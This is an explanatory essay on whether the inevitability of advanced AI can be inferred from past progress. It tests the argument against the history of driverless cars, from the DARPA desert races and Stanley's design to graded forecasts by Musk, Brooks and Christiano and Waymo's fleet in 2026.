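# Can the inevitability of advanced AI be inferred from current progress? Trend extrapolation and the record of driverless cars

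## What does it mean to call advanced AI inevitable, and how does the argument from progress run?

Advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. People often argue that it is bound to come because AI keeps passing milestones, each a single publicised success at a task machines had not managed before. Computers have won at chess, cars have driven themselves across a desert, and chatbots have passed law exams. They expect machines to master the remaining tasks too. Driverless cars are a good test of this argument because their first successes are two decades old, so we can check what followed.

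DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for autonomous vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. In a second race, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won in just under seven hours. In *Grand Challenge*, a page on its own history, DARPA credits these races with helping to create a research community that, a decade later, made fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century".

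That quarter-century is over, and fleets of driverless vehicles now exist, so DARPA's prediction came true, at least loosely. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started the Google project that became Waymo, which had driverless cars in five US cities by R&D World's count. Mining companies haul ore in driverless trucks. It is less clear what kind of certainty DARPA had in mind.

### Four claims in one word

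Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean any of these:

- It is possible in principle.
- It will arrive eventually, if research continues.
- It will arrive by a certain date.
- Nobody could prevent it.

Evidence for one of these claims can fail to support the others. Days after the 2005 race, Vision Systems Design reported in *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* that the results proved autonomous vehicles could cover long distances over difficult terrain at the speeds the military required. That is a claim about possibility, and a single finisher would have been enough to support it. But the contest also served a mandate to make one-third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge*, a journal article on the races. A robot car averaging 19 miles an hour through the desert is very little evidence about whether that mandate would be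 met, because the size of a future robot fleet depends on budgets and on how the vehicles cope with places much busier than a desert. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) gave no date when it described its longer-term aim of speeding up work on the foundations of vehicles that could ultimately replace people in hazardous operations.

A technology can also be possible without ever being built. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that nobody has reproduced a human by cloning, although the means have existed for over a decade. Lovely concedes that if humans survive for many millennia, no one can know that they won't eventually build AGI. He objects when people conclude from this that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile.

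Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, blames much of this slide on the missing time limit. Almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, so a speaker can defend the word "inevitable" by pointing to the far future, then use it to justify building the technology today. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the word. Calling AGI "5-inevitable" means that it must come within five years, which can turn out to be wrong.

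Someone can also think that a technology is inevitable but that its arrival date is not fixed. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in 2026 that the world delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Its researchers believe that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### The premises of the argument

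Written out in full, the argument from progress has five premises.

1. Some measure of what machines can do, or of what goes into building them, has been rising.
2. The measure will keep rising.
3. Some level of the measure amounts to advanced AI.
4. A system that reaches that level will become dependable in ordinary use.
5. Nobody stops the work first.

Predicting a date from this argument also requires numbers for how fast the measure rises and what level is high enough.

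Each premise may be likely, but the chance that all of them are true is lower. Suppose the past rise is certain and each of the other four premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. This is a lower bound on the probability of advanced AI, which could also arrive by a route the argument overlooks. But a two-in-three chance is too low to call an outcome inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish people who think an AI transformation is likely from people who think it is certain, and observe that the second group must be sure of every assumption in their reasoning.

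The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the clearest case for certainty in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That quantity doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He estimated the capacity of one human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that capacity around 2023. He thought that to prevent this progress people "would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition", and concluded that computers would inevitably match and then vastly exceed the brain.

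Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put forward a more guarded version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He writes that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues", which he says is not certain. He also says the creation of powerful AI became "probably inevitable" when people invented the transistor. He supports that claim separately from the trend, by arguing that the recipe is simple and that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead.

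### What supports each premise

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by assuming that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. It supports only the step from the first premise to the second.

The evidence for the past rise is a record of the same quantity, measured the same way throughout. Kurzweil's 49 machines are evidence of this kind, but they have a weakness, because famous machines tend to be good ones.

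Whether the rise will continue depends on what drives it and what could limit it. Forecasters can test their method by hindcasting, which means hiding the later values in an old data set and trying to predict them from the earlier ones.

Kurzweil attributes progress in computing to feedback, since better computers help people design better computers. In his model, computing power V is proportional to accumulated knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, and W grows exponentially. This result depends on the assumption that discoveries get no harder to make. If the growth rate were instead proportional to the square root of W, doubling what people know would less than double the pace of discovery, and W would grow only as the square of time. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every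 13 years, which counts against the simple model. Kurzweil has a partial answer, because a fuller version of his model includes exponentially growing spending, which can make up for harder problems as long as the money keeps coming.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If it starts at Q and takes d years to double (its doubling time), it reaches Q × 2^(t/d) after t years. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. A person who saw it grow by 1 in the first year and expected the same increase every year would have predicted 11. Kurzweil thinks most long-range forecasts go wrong in this way.

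When growth keeps doubling, even a large error in the level required changes the predicted date only a little. If Kurzweil's figure for the brain were too low by a factor of 1,000, at one doubling a year his date would slip by only about ten years. He makes much the same point himself. But this holds only while the doubling continues, and many things double for a while and then stop. An S-curve is growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The right-hand column below shows one with a ceiling of 100, where each year's gain is the current value multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still left.

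| Year | Steady doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 64 | 47 |
| 7 | 128 | 72 |
| 8 | 256 | 92 |

The columns agree to the nearest whole number through year 3, and an observer in year 4 could not tell them apart because any real measurement has some error.

Kurzweil accepts that every single method follows an S-curve. He predicted that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. His "law of accelerating returns" concerns the succession of methods: when one levels off, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and overall progress continues. He counted five methods of computing up to 2001. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used in a later book, thinks the whole succession may be the steep middle of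 one larger S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis's own work illustrates how hard it is to predict where a curve will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 percent of people, a figure he described as notional. Adoption in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising.

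Even if a trend continues, someone still has to say which point on it counts as advanced AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion text to a book on the dangers of such AI, grants that straight lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but objects that nobody knows which abilities correspond to which points on the line. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. People can project perplexity forward, but they can't tell how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess until they run it. Kurzweil likewise called brain-scale hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. He expected the missing software to come from copying the brain, with microscopic robots scanning it from inside by about 2030, but his graph of computer prices is not evidence for that forecast.

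Evidence of dependability comes from long records of everyday operation. In supervised driving, the car drives itself while a person watches and must be ready to take over. In a driverless service, cars carry the public with nobody at the wheel, usually within a mapped area. Tesla's Autopilot is supervised, while Waymo runs a driverless service. An intervention, called a "disengagement" in official reports, is a moment when a human takes over from the car. A car that needs one intervention every 1,000 miles might be a pleasure to use with an alert owner in the driver's seat. But a driverless fleet of such cars covering a million miles a day would need 1,000 interventions daily, with no drivers in the cars to make them.

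Amodei similarly distinguishes AI's abilities from their effects on society. He thinks AI more capable than everyone could be only a year or two away, with many of those effects taking a few years longer.

The last premise is about people, so the evidence for it lies in law, money, rivalry and the fate of earlier technologies. Amodei considers stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", mainly because authoritarian states would continue developing it. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, objects that the belief that some other company will build AGI anyway gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was and raced to build it first. If they are right, the truth of this premise depends partly on how many people accept it,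 so it is not purely a fact about technology.

### One success and a series of measurements

Many popular arguments reason from a milestone without measuring progress. A milestone is excellent evidence that something can happen, but it does not show how fast progress is being made, so it cannot support a predicted date. A long list of milestones is not much better. Chess, desert driving and law exams cannot be measured in the same unit, and such lists leave out failures because people compile them from tasks machines have already done. The first-step fallacy is treating a first success as progress along a continuous path to the final goal, when the rest of the way may need something different.

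A measured series records the same quantity repeatedly, so it does have a rate. One series now used for AI tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, usual­ly 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Amodei cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. Similar estimates for older and newer models form a series with a doubling time, which anyone can extend and later check. The series does not establish how many hours, at what reliability, would amount to an expert's job.

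The desert races had no finishers in 2004 and five in 2005. Those two numbers don't establish a yearly rate of improvement, still less one that applies to city traffic. The courses differed, and the number of finishers depends partly on how many teams enter.

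## What did the long autonomous drives show?

No vehicle in the 2004 desert race completed more than 5 percent (about seven miles) of the 142-mile course. Thrun recalls in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) that many people took this as a sign that the technology was not ready. Less than nineteen months later, five of 23 starters finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit, so extrapolating from the 2004 failure would also have misled people.

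Stanford's entry, Stanley, was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and six computers in its boot. It won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds with nobody inside. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* how the car worked and what went wrong during the race. DARPA had told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get through the course, so the team treated the race as a software problem.

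### How Stanley drove

The software needed a more accurate estimate of the car's position than satellite positioning (GPS) alone could provide. The software therefore combined GPS with a GPS compass, motion sensors and counts of wheel turns in a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the car's next state from the last one and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter updated 15 quantities 100 times a second. When GPS dropped out, the filter assumed the car could move only in the direction it was pointing, and the car slowed to 10 mph. In one test on a paved road, the estimate was off by only 1.7 metres after 1.3 kilometres without GPS.

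Five laser range finders on the roof, each tilted at a different angle, scanned the ground out to about 25 metres. The software combined their readings into a grid map of the terrain. If two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, the software marked that spot as an obstacle.

On its own, this rule worked badly, labelling 12.6 percent of the drivable ground in the team's test data as obstacles. If the estimate of the car's tilt is wrong by half a degree, a point 30 metres ahead appears about 26 centimetres too high or too low, which is more than the 15-centimetre threshold the team tried. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser readings, because the tilt estimate drifted. They changed the rule to require stronger evidence of an obstacle when the readings were further apart in time. To tune it, they had a person drive over clear ground and counted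 everything under the wheels as drivable. The share of drivable ground labelled as obstacles fell to 0.002 percent.

Lasers with this range allowed safe driving at up to 25 mph, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35 mph to finish. A camera had a longer range, but a fixed description of a road would not work because dust, sunlight and changes of surface alter how a road looks. The team therefore used the laser data to train the camera software during the race. The software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had already found to be drivable, located it in the camera image and learned its colours. It then searched the rest of the image for connected areas of similar colour, often finding road 70 metres away. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass in a qualifying run, the software took less than a second to learn to treat grass as drivable.

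Stanley's camera affected only the car's speed, not its steering, because colour can change on flat ground. If the software could not find 40 metres of clear road, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to a robot from Carnegie Mellon University.

To choose a path, the software started from a smoothed line along the route DARPA had supplied. Ten times a second it compared paths that differed in how far they shifted left or right of this line, and how sharply. It penalized each path for hitting obstacles, leaving the permitted corridor or straying from the middle of the road, and chose the one with the lowest total penalty. Keeping to the middle was surprisingly useful because rocks and fence posts mostly stand at the edges of desert roads, so the car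 could avoid most of them without having to detect them.

A short formula then turned the chosen path into a steering angle:

δ = ψ + arctan(kx/u)

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels, ψ is the angle between the car's heading and the path, x is the sideways distance from the path, u is the speed and k is a constant. When x is zero, the wheels point along the path. Otherwise, the second term turns them back towards it, more gently at high speed. For small errors, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is time, so the car returns to the path smoothly.

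### What the rules removed

Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 waypoints, about one every 70 metres. The file also gave the width of the permitted corridor, from 3 to 30 metres, and speed limits from 5 to 50 mph. The robots therefore had no route to plan. On 68 percent of the course, Stanley's speed was set by those limits or by cornering limits that the software had calculated in advance.

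There was no moving traffic either. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could pass it as a static obstacle. Stanley met only one other robot, Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander, which it passed this way at mile 101.5. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) adds that nobody was allowed to drive the course beforehand, so the contest did at least test the robots on unfamiliar ground.

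A car that followed the waypoints blindly would probably not have finished. In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest part of the course, a bank of earth reached well into the corridor from the left. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line, and the team suspects driving on the line would have ended its run in many places.

The winning run also had faults. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, and the resulting timing errors put phantom obstacles on the map. The car swerved noticeably four times to avoid them. One swerve took it onto the roadside bank, which happened to be drivable, and another took place on an open lake bed. On a busy street, the same fault could have sent the car into the next lane.

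The team's test log is more informative about progress than the race result. The average distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to take over rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failures. These figures form a measured series, but they cover less than a year of desert driving, and 418 miles without such a failure is too short a distance to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

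Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that their car, Stanley, could not drive in traffic and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

### The 2007 contest brought traffic back

DARPA's next contest, the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, at a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to the qualifying event, and 11 vehicles reached the final. They drove under California traffic rules and shared the streets with one another and about three dozen ordinary cars.

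DARPA now gave each robot a series of checkpoints, and the robot had to choose its own route between them. *Junior*, by Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, describes the contest and Stanford's entry. Each vehicle had to merge into moving traffic, turn left across oncoming cars, take its turn at intersections with several stop signs, park, and make a U-turn if something blocked the road.

Stanley's sensors had pointed forwards, but Junior needed to detect vehicles on all sides. Its software found moving vehicles by comparing two laser scans taken a moment apart. If an obstacle in one scan stood where the other showed empty space, something had probably moved. After about three sightings, the software could usually track the object and estimate its speed. Junior planned its route by calculating the expected driving time to its goal from every point on the map, so it could find another way when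 a road was closed.

Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the DARPA Urban Challenge. It averaged 14 mph over roughly 55 miles and finished 20 minutes ahead of Junior, which came second, according to Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge*. *Autonomous driving in urban environments*, a paper on Boss, divides Boss's decisions into three layers: which streets to take, when to change lanes or give way, and exactly how to move.

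That is slower than Stanley's average in the desert, but the task was much closer to ordinary driving, though still a good deal easier than driving in a real city. Each team received a digital map of lanes, stop signs and parking areas, and an aerial photograph it could use to improve the map by hand before the event. No speed limit was above 30 mph, and the cars were not required to obey traffic lights or deal with pedestrians.

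Traffic lights and pedestrians remained hard to handle, as did other drivers' signals, according to Chris Urmson, who directed technology for the Boss team. In Washington Technology's *Pedal to the metal* (2008), Urmson explains that the layout of traffic lights usually differs from one intersection to the next, that pedestrians, unlike cars, can move in any direction, and that drivers in dense traffic use eye contact and gestures to settle who goes first. Thrun, who thought both contests "far simpler than everyday driving", later noted that neither had tested how robots cope with changes such as construction zones.

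### Long drives with a person on board

DARPA's contests used cars with no one inside, on courses closed to ordinary traffic. Other teams' autonomous cars went much further, on public roads among ordinary drivers, with someone in the car to take over. The first famous drives of this kind took place ten years before Stanley's win.

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan, on a trip they called "No Hands Across America". In recollections published in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), Jochem put the autonomous share at 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. The system cost less than $20,000. Pomerleau and Jochem (1996), in *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*, describe how their software, RALPH, used camera images to judge the curve of the road and the car's position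 in its lane.

RALPH only steered. The two researchers worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that they also took the wheel when newly paved roads had no lane markings, or when low sun and shadows confused the software. The 98.2 percent described as "autonomous" therefore means that a computer was steering while a person controlled the speed.

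That November, Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich drove its Mercedes, VaMP, from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The car controlled its own speed as well as its steering, using black-and-white cameras. Dickmanns (2021), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, reports more than 1,600 kilometres (about 1,000 miles) of autonomous driving, with no human support needed for about 95 percent of the distance attempted. The longest unbroken stretch was close to 160 kilometres, and the car reached almost 180 km/h on an open section of motorway.

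A safety driver supervised, set the desired speed and used the indicator to request each of the more than 400 lane changes, which the car then carried out. VaMP's vision system did not cover the road behind the car on this trip. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on the group's work, explains that the safety driver also had to watch for distant obstacles at top speed. The system could not handle construction sites, because German road crews paint temporary lane lines in yellow over the permanent white ones, and the two look the same in a black-and-white image.

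The American team's percentage is higher, but its computer had an easier task, so the two figures can't be compared directly as measures of progress, even though both describe long motorway drives in the same year.

Twenty years later the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, and said the car drove itself 99 percent of the time. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* describes two occasions when the drivers stepped in, once when the car did not readily move into a busy left lane and once in a construction zone. VaMP had also failed in a construction zone, but Delphi's car needed help there despite having colour cameras, radar and lasers.

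The first documented coast-to-coast drive without an intervention came thirty years after 1995, when someone looking at percentages alone might have thought the problem was 98 percent solved.

David Moss, a Tesla owner, made that drive in December 2025, travelling from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in a Model 3 running Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. The software did all the steering, braking and accelerating, including parking at charging stations, while Moss supervised. Moss reported the distance as 2,732.4 miles and the time as 2 days and 20 hours in a post that Teslarati quotes. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) calls it "one of the first verified coast-to-coast drives" without interventions.

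Tesla did not explain who had verified the drive. But Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Driver Logs 11,000 Miles Without Touching the Wheel* reports that Business Insider checked Moss's account against the car's data and travel logs, so the claim does not rest on his word alone. According to DIY Wrap Club, a vendor's blog and a weak source, Moss chose a route that avoided border checkpoints and other places where he knew he would have to take over.

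In January 2026 a team led by Alex Roy, an investor and former motoring writer, drove a Tesla Model S from Los Angeles to New York. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised a self-driven trip on this route by the end of 2017. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reports that the car covered 3,081 miles in 58 hours and 22 minutes, including more than ten hours of charging. The software did all the driving, some of it through snow, while Roy and the others supervised. It disengaged once, when Roy touched the wheel by accident. Roy, who used to write for Hurd's publication, supplied the account and says that two cameras filmed the whole trip. Hurd says Roy is not a Tesla loyalist.

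Roy's team had been testing each new version of the software against Musk's promise, and this was their first run without an intervention. More people hear about a clean run than about the attempts before it, and those who hear only about the success will tend to overestimate how often the software completes the trip without an intervention.

The number of interventions also depends on the supervisor, so the same software could produce different records with different people in the driver's seat. At one point the car left a team member behind at a rest stop in Pennsylvania. The others accepted a 90-minute detour to fetch him because they did not want to switch the software off. Most drivers would have taken the wheel and turned round. Moss also had a reason not to intervene, since doing so would have ended a long run of miles without interventions. A nervous supervisor can raise the count.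 Dickmanns suspects that one interruption at high speed in 1995 happened because the safety driver did not trust VaMP to see far enough ahead.

Each drive proves that its task can be done at least once under the conditions of that day. Stanley had a supplied corridor and no moving traffic, while the two Teslas had people ready to take over at any moment.

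## What was predicted for driverless cars, and what happened?

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers could take over. They gave driving as an example of work that would be very hard to automate. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so much at once that they found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. That same year, no robot got much past mile seven of DARPA's desert course. Nineteen months later, five robots finished a desert course, and in 2007 robots were turning left across traffic at Victorville.

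Those successes encouraged the opposite mistake of expecting driverless cars too soon. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for a driverless-car project in 2009. Within a few years its managers were predicting when the cars would arrive, and carmakers soon did the same, but most of the predicted dates passed without the cars arriving.

### Twelve forecasts and their outcomes

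Several of the forecasts below come from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976. His May 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed* collects promises by Elon Musk and others, and his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* grades the dated forecasts he made on January 1, 2018. For forecasts that still haven't come true, the error is measured up to December 2026 and will grow.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
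|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane | A left turn across traffic would be very hard to automate | No date | Robots made such turns in a 2007 contest | Too cautious, with no date to measure from |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | About 3 years too optimistic |
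| 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models would be ready for sale | 2020 | Nissan's cars still needed an attentive driver | At least 6 years too optimistic |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Driverless cars would be so plentiful that his son would not need a licence (a hope) | 2020 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 | At least 6 years too optimistic |
| April 2016 | Paul Christiano | 60 percent chance of public driverless rides in 10 US cities | July 2023 | The tenth city opened in 2026 | About 3 years late |
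| August 2016 | Ford | A mass-produced car for ride services, with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford's driverless partner closed in 2022 | About 5 years too optimistic so far |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | A private team did it in January 2026, supervising throughout | 8 years too optimistic |
| January 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in a major US city before the due date | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 | About 8 years too cautious |
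| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A million cars so reliable that nobody needs to pay attention | 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026, some of them supervised | At least 6 years too optimistic |
| May 2019 | Brooks | No Tesla taxis would carry the public without a safety driver | End of 2020 | There were none | Correct |
| July 2023 | Paul Christiano | Even chance of public driverless rides in 10 of the 50 largest US cities | Early 2026 | Waymo got there by about October 2026 | Less than a year late |
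| January 2026 | Brooks | Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was "years away" | No date | Tesla put dozens into service in September 2026 | Too cautious |

Musk's predictions were the furthest off. In 2015 he also predicted "complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017, and in 2017 he said people would be able to sleep safely in their cars in about two years. Owners still have to supervise the software.

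The coast-to-coast drive is the only one of Musk's promises in the table that anyone has come close to fulfilling. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* counted David Moss's December 2025 trip, but only "sort of", because Tesla did not make the drive itself and the car finished in South Carolina. Alex Roy's team reached New York the next month. Both cars carried a supervisor, but Musk had said the car would drive completely by itself, so his prediction was off by at least eight years.

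Some people took the 2019 promise as a forecast of a million robotaxis. Brooks replied publicly that the actual number at the end of 2020 would be zero. Kai-Fu Lee, a major investor in Chinese AI companies and normally an enthusiast, offered to eat the cars if a million of them appeared.

Other executives were no more accurate. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions by senior people in the industry, which he dates to 2017. Eighteen were due in 2025 or earlier, and by his count none of those had come true at the start of 2026. But he assembled the chart to show how strong the hype was, and he is strict about what counts as driverless.

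His strictness also affects how he grades his own forecast. He accepts that by 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" one he had not expected before 2032. But he does not call the forecast wrong, because the cars do not stop everywhere a human taxi driver would and because Waymo's staff help them remotely. He writes that a car is believed to get this help every few miles.

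Newer figures suggest remote help is less frequent. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the data Waymo reported to California for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 200 miles. That count may leave out help given to moving cars. Even with remote help, Waymo runs a driverless service in the ordinary sense, and by that standard Brooks was eight years too cautious.

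Brooks made a similar error about Tesla, after years of rightly discounting Musk's promises. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the taxi without a steering wheel that Musk had promised never appeared. Eight months later, ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) reported dozens of them on the streets of Austin.

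### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He went on to make about a dozen such bets, because everyone seemed to disagree with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent, but he lowered it to 50 to 60 percent by mid-2017 and to below 50 percent by 2018.

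He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He relied on the general argument that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's limitations will last. He meant the bets to test that principle more than to make money. With a 60 percent chance of winning, an even bet of $100 has an expected profit of only $20.

He lost. In July 2023 he thought Phoenix may have been the first place to meet his standard, in 2022, and that San Francisco was close to meeting it. Other services were open only to some people or only at some hours. One Cruise customer in San Francisco could ride only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and only in half of the city.

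Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent given the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. By 2023 the technology and the regulations were good enough for some cities, so when the tenth city was reached depended on events nobody could have foreseen in detail, including a pandemic that set back ride services.

The dozen bets he lost were all on nearly the same event, so they are little more informative about his judgement than a single loss, which is weak evidence. If the true chance of success was 60 percent, the chance of failure was 40 percent, compared with 65 percent if the true chance of success was 35 percent. The failure therefore favours the lower estimate by 65 to 40, which is a reason to shift towards it but hardly refutes the higher one.

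In 2023, someone asked Christiano whether he would take the same bet for July 2028, and he said yes. This time he specified that a member of the public could hail a car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. His median estimate was about two and a half years, meaning he thought this as likely as not to happen by then. For a harder condition in some of his original bets, his median was three and a half years. Within a minute of posting these estimates, he had raised the first from two years and the second from two and a half, and he told readers to take that as a sign of how unstable they were.

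By Brooks's count, Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 after service began in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. So Waymo reached its tenth city between two and a half and just over three years after the deadline for the original bets. It took more than five years to start service in its first five cities, then added nine more in eight months.

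The revised forecast has stricter terms. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists the 14 places. Twelve remain after excluding Orlando, which is too small to be among the 50 largest cities, and Tampa, which is on the borderline. The services that opened in September began by gradually admitting people from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car from October 14. If the older services were also open to everyone by then, the total is eleven large cities, even without Denver.

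Austin and Atlanta arguably shouldn't count, because people there request a Waymo through Uber's app and may get a human driver instead. If they are excluded, San José, which lies inside Waymo's Bay Area zone, and Fort Worth, where Tesla started in November, would replace them. On any of these readings, Christiano's median of early 2026 was less than a year too soon, which is impressive for someone who said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements.

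The harder condition was that the service should cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Coverage is the share of days on which the weather allows the cars to run, multiplied by the share of commute endpoints inside the service zone. For example, a service that runs on 95 percent of days and has 60 percent of the endpoints in its zone covers 57 percent, which is enough. Waymo's Houston zone was about 50 square miles in September, in a city of roughly 640, so it almost certainly fails. Several other cities have zones about as small. Christiano's median for this version is early 2027, which now looks too early.

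### The service in late 2026

Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Most were in a few places. Bloomberg figures reproduced by Herger show more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The zones in the same list total about 1,600 square miles. At the end of October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

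The best ridership data are for California, where companies have to report to a state commission. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard calculates that this was 50 percent more than a year earlier.

National figures are rougher. Herger suggests that Waymo might be giving 4 million rides a month, an estimate scaled up from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area figure is hard to believe, because all of California, including Los Angeles, had only about 1.5 million rides in its busiest month. California has about 56 percent of the cars in Herger's list. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be around 640,000 rides a week. It is probably somewhat lower, since Waymo had only just opened in several of the other cities.

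Growth has not been steady. California rides fell by 3 percent between the second and third quarters, although Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand over the summer, or that cars were driving in new areas before service opened there. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months before the end of July (it stopped again in November), and its cars may have been poorly distributed while the freeways reopened. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

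Waymo plans to grow much faster. DiMauro reports that it wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To reach 8,000 by then, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

The estimates for August 2025 that Brooks quotes add up to about 1,800 cars, so the fleet was taking a little over a year to double. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 8,700 by the end of 2027. To reach 20,000 by then, it would have to double every six months. The carmakers' record with their 2021 targets is a reason to be wary of such a plan, but Waymo's record is better. It promised five new cities for 2026 and had opened nine by September.

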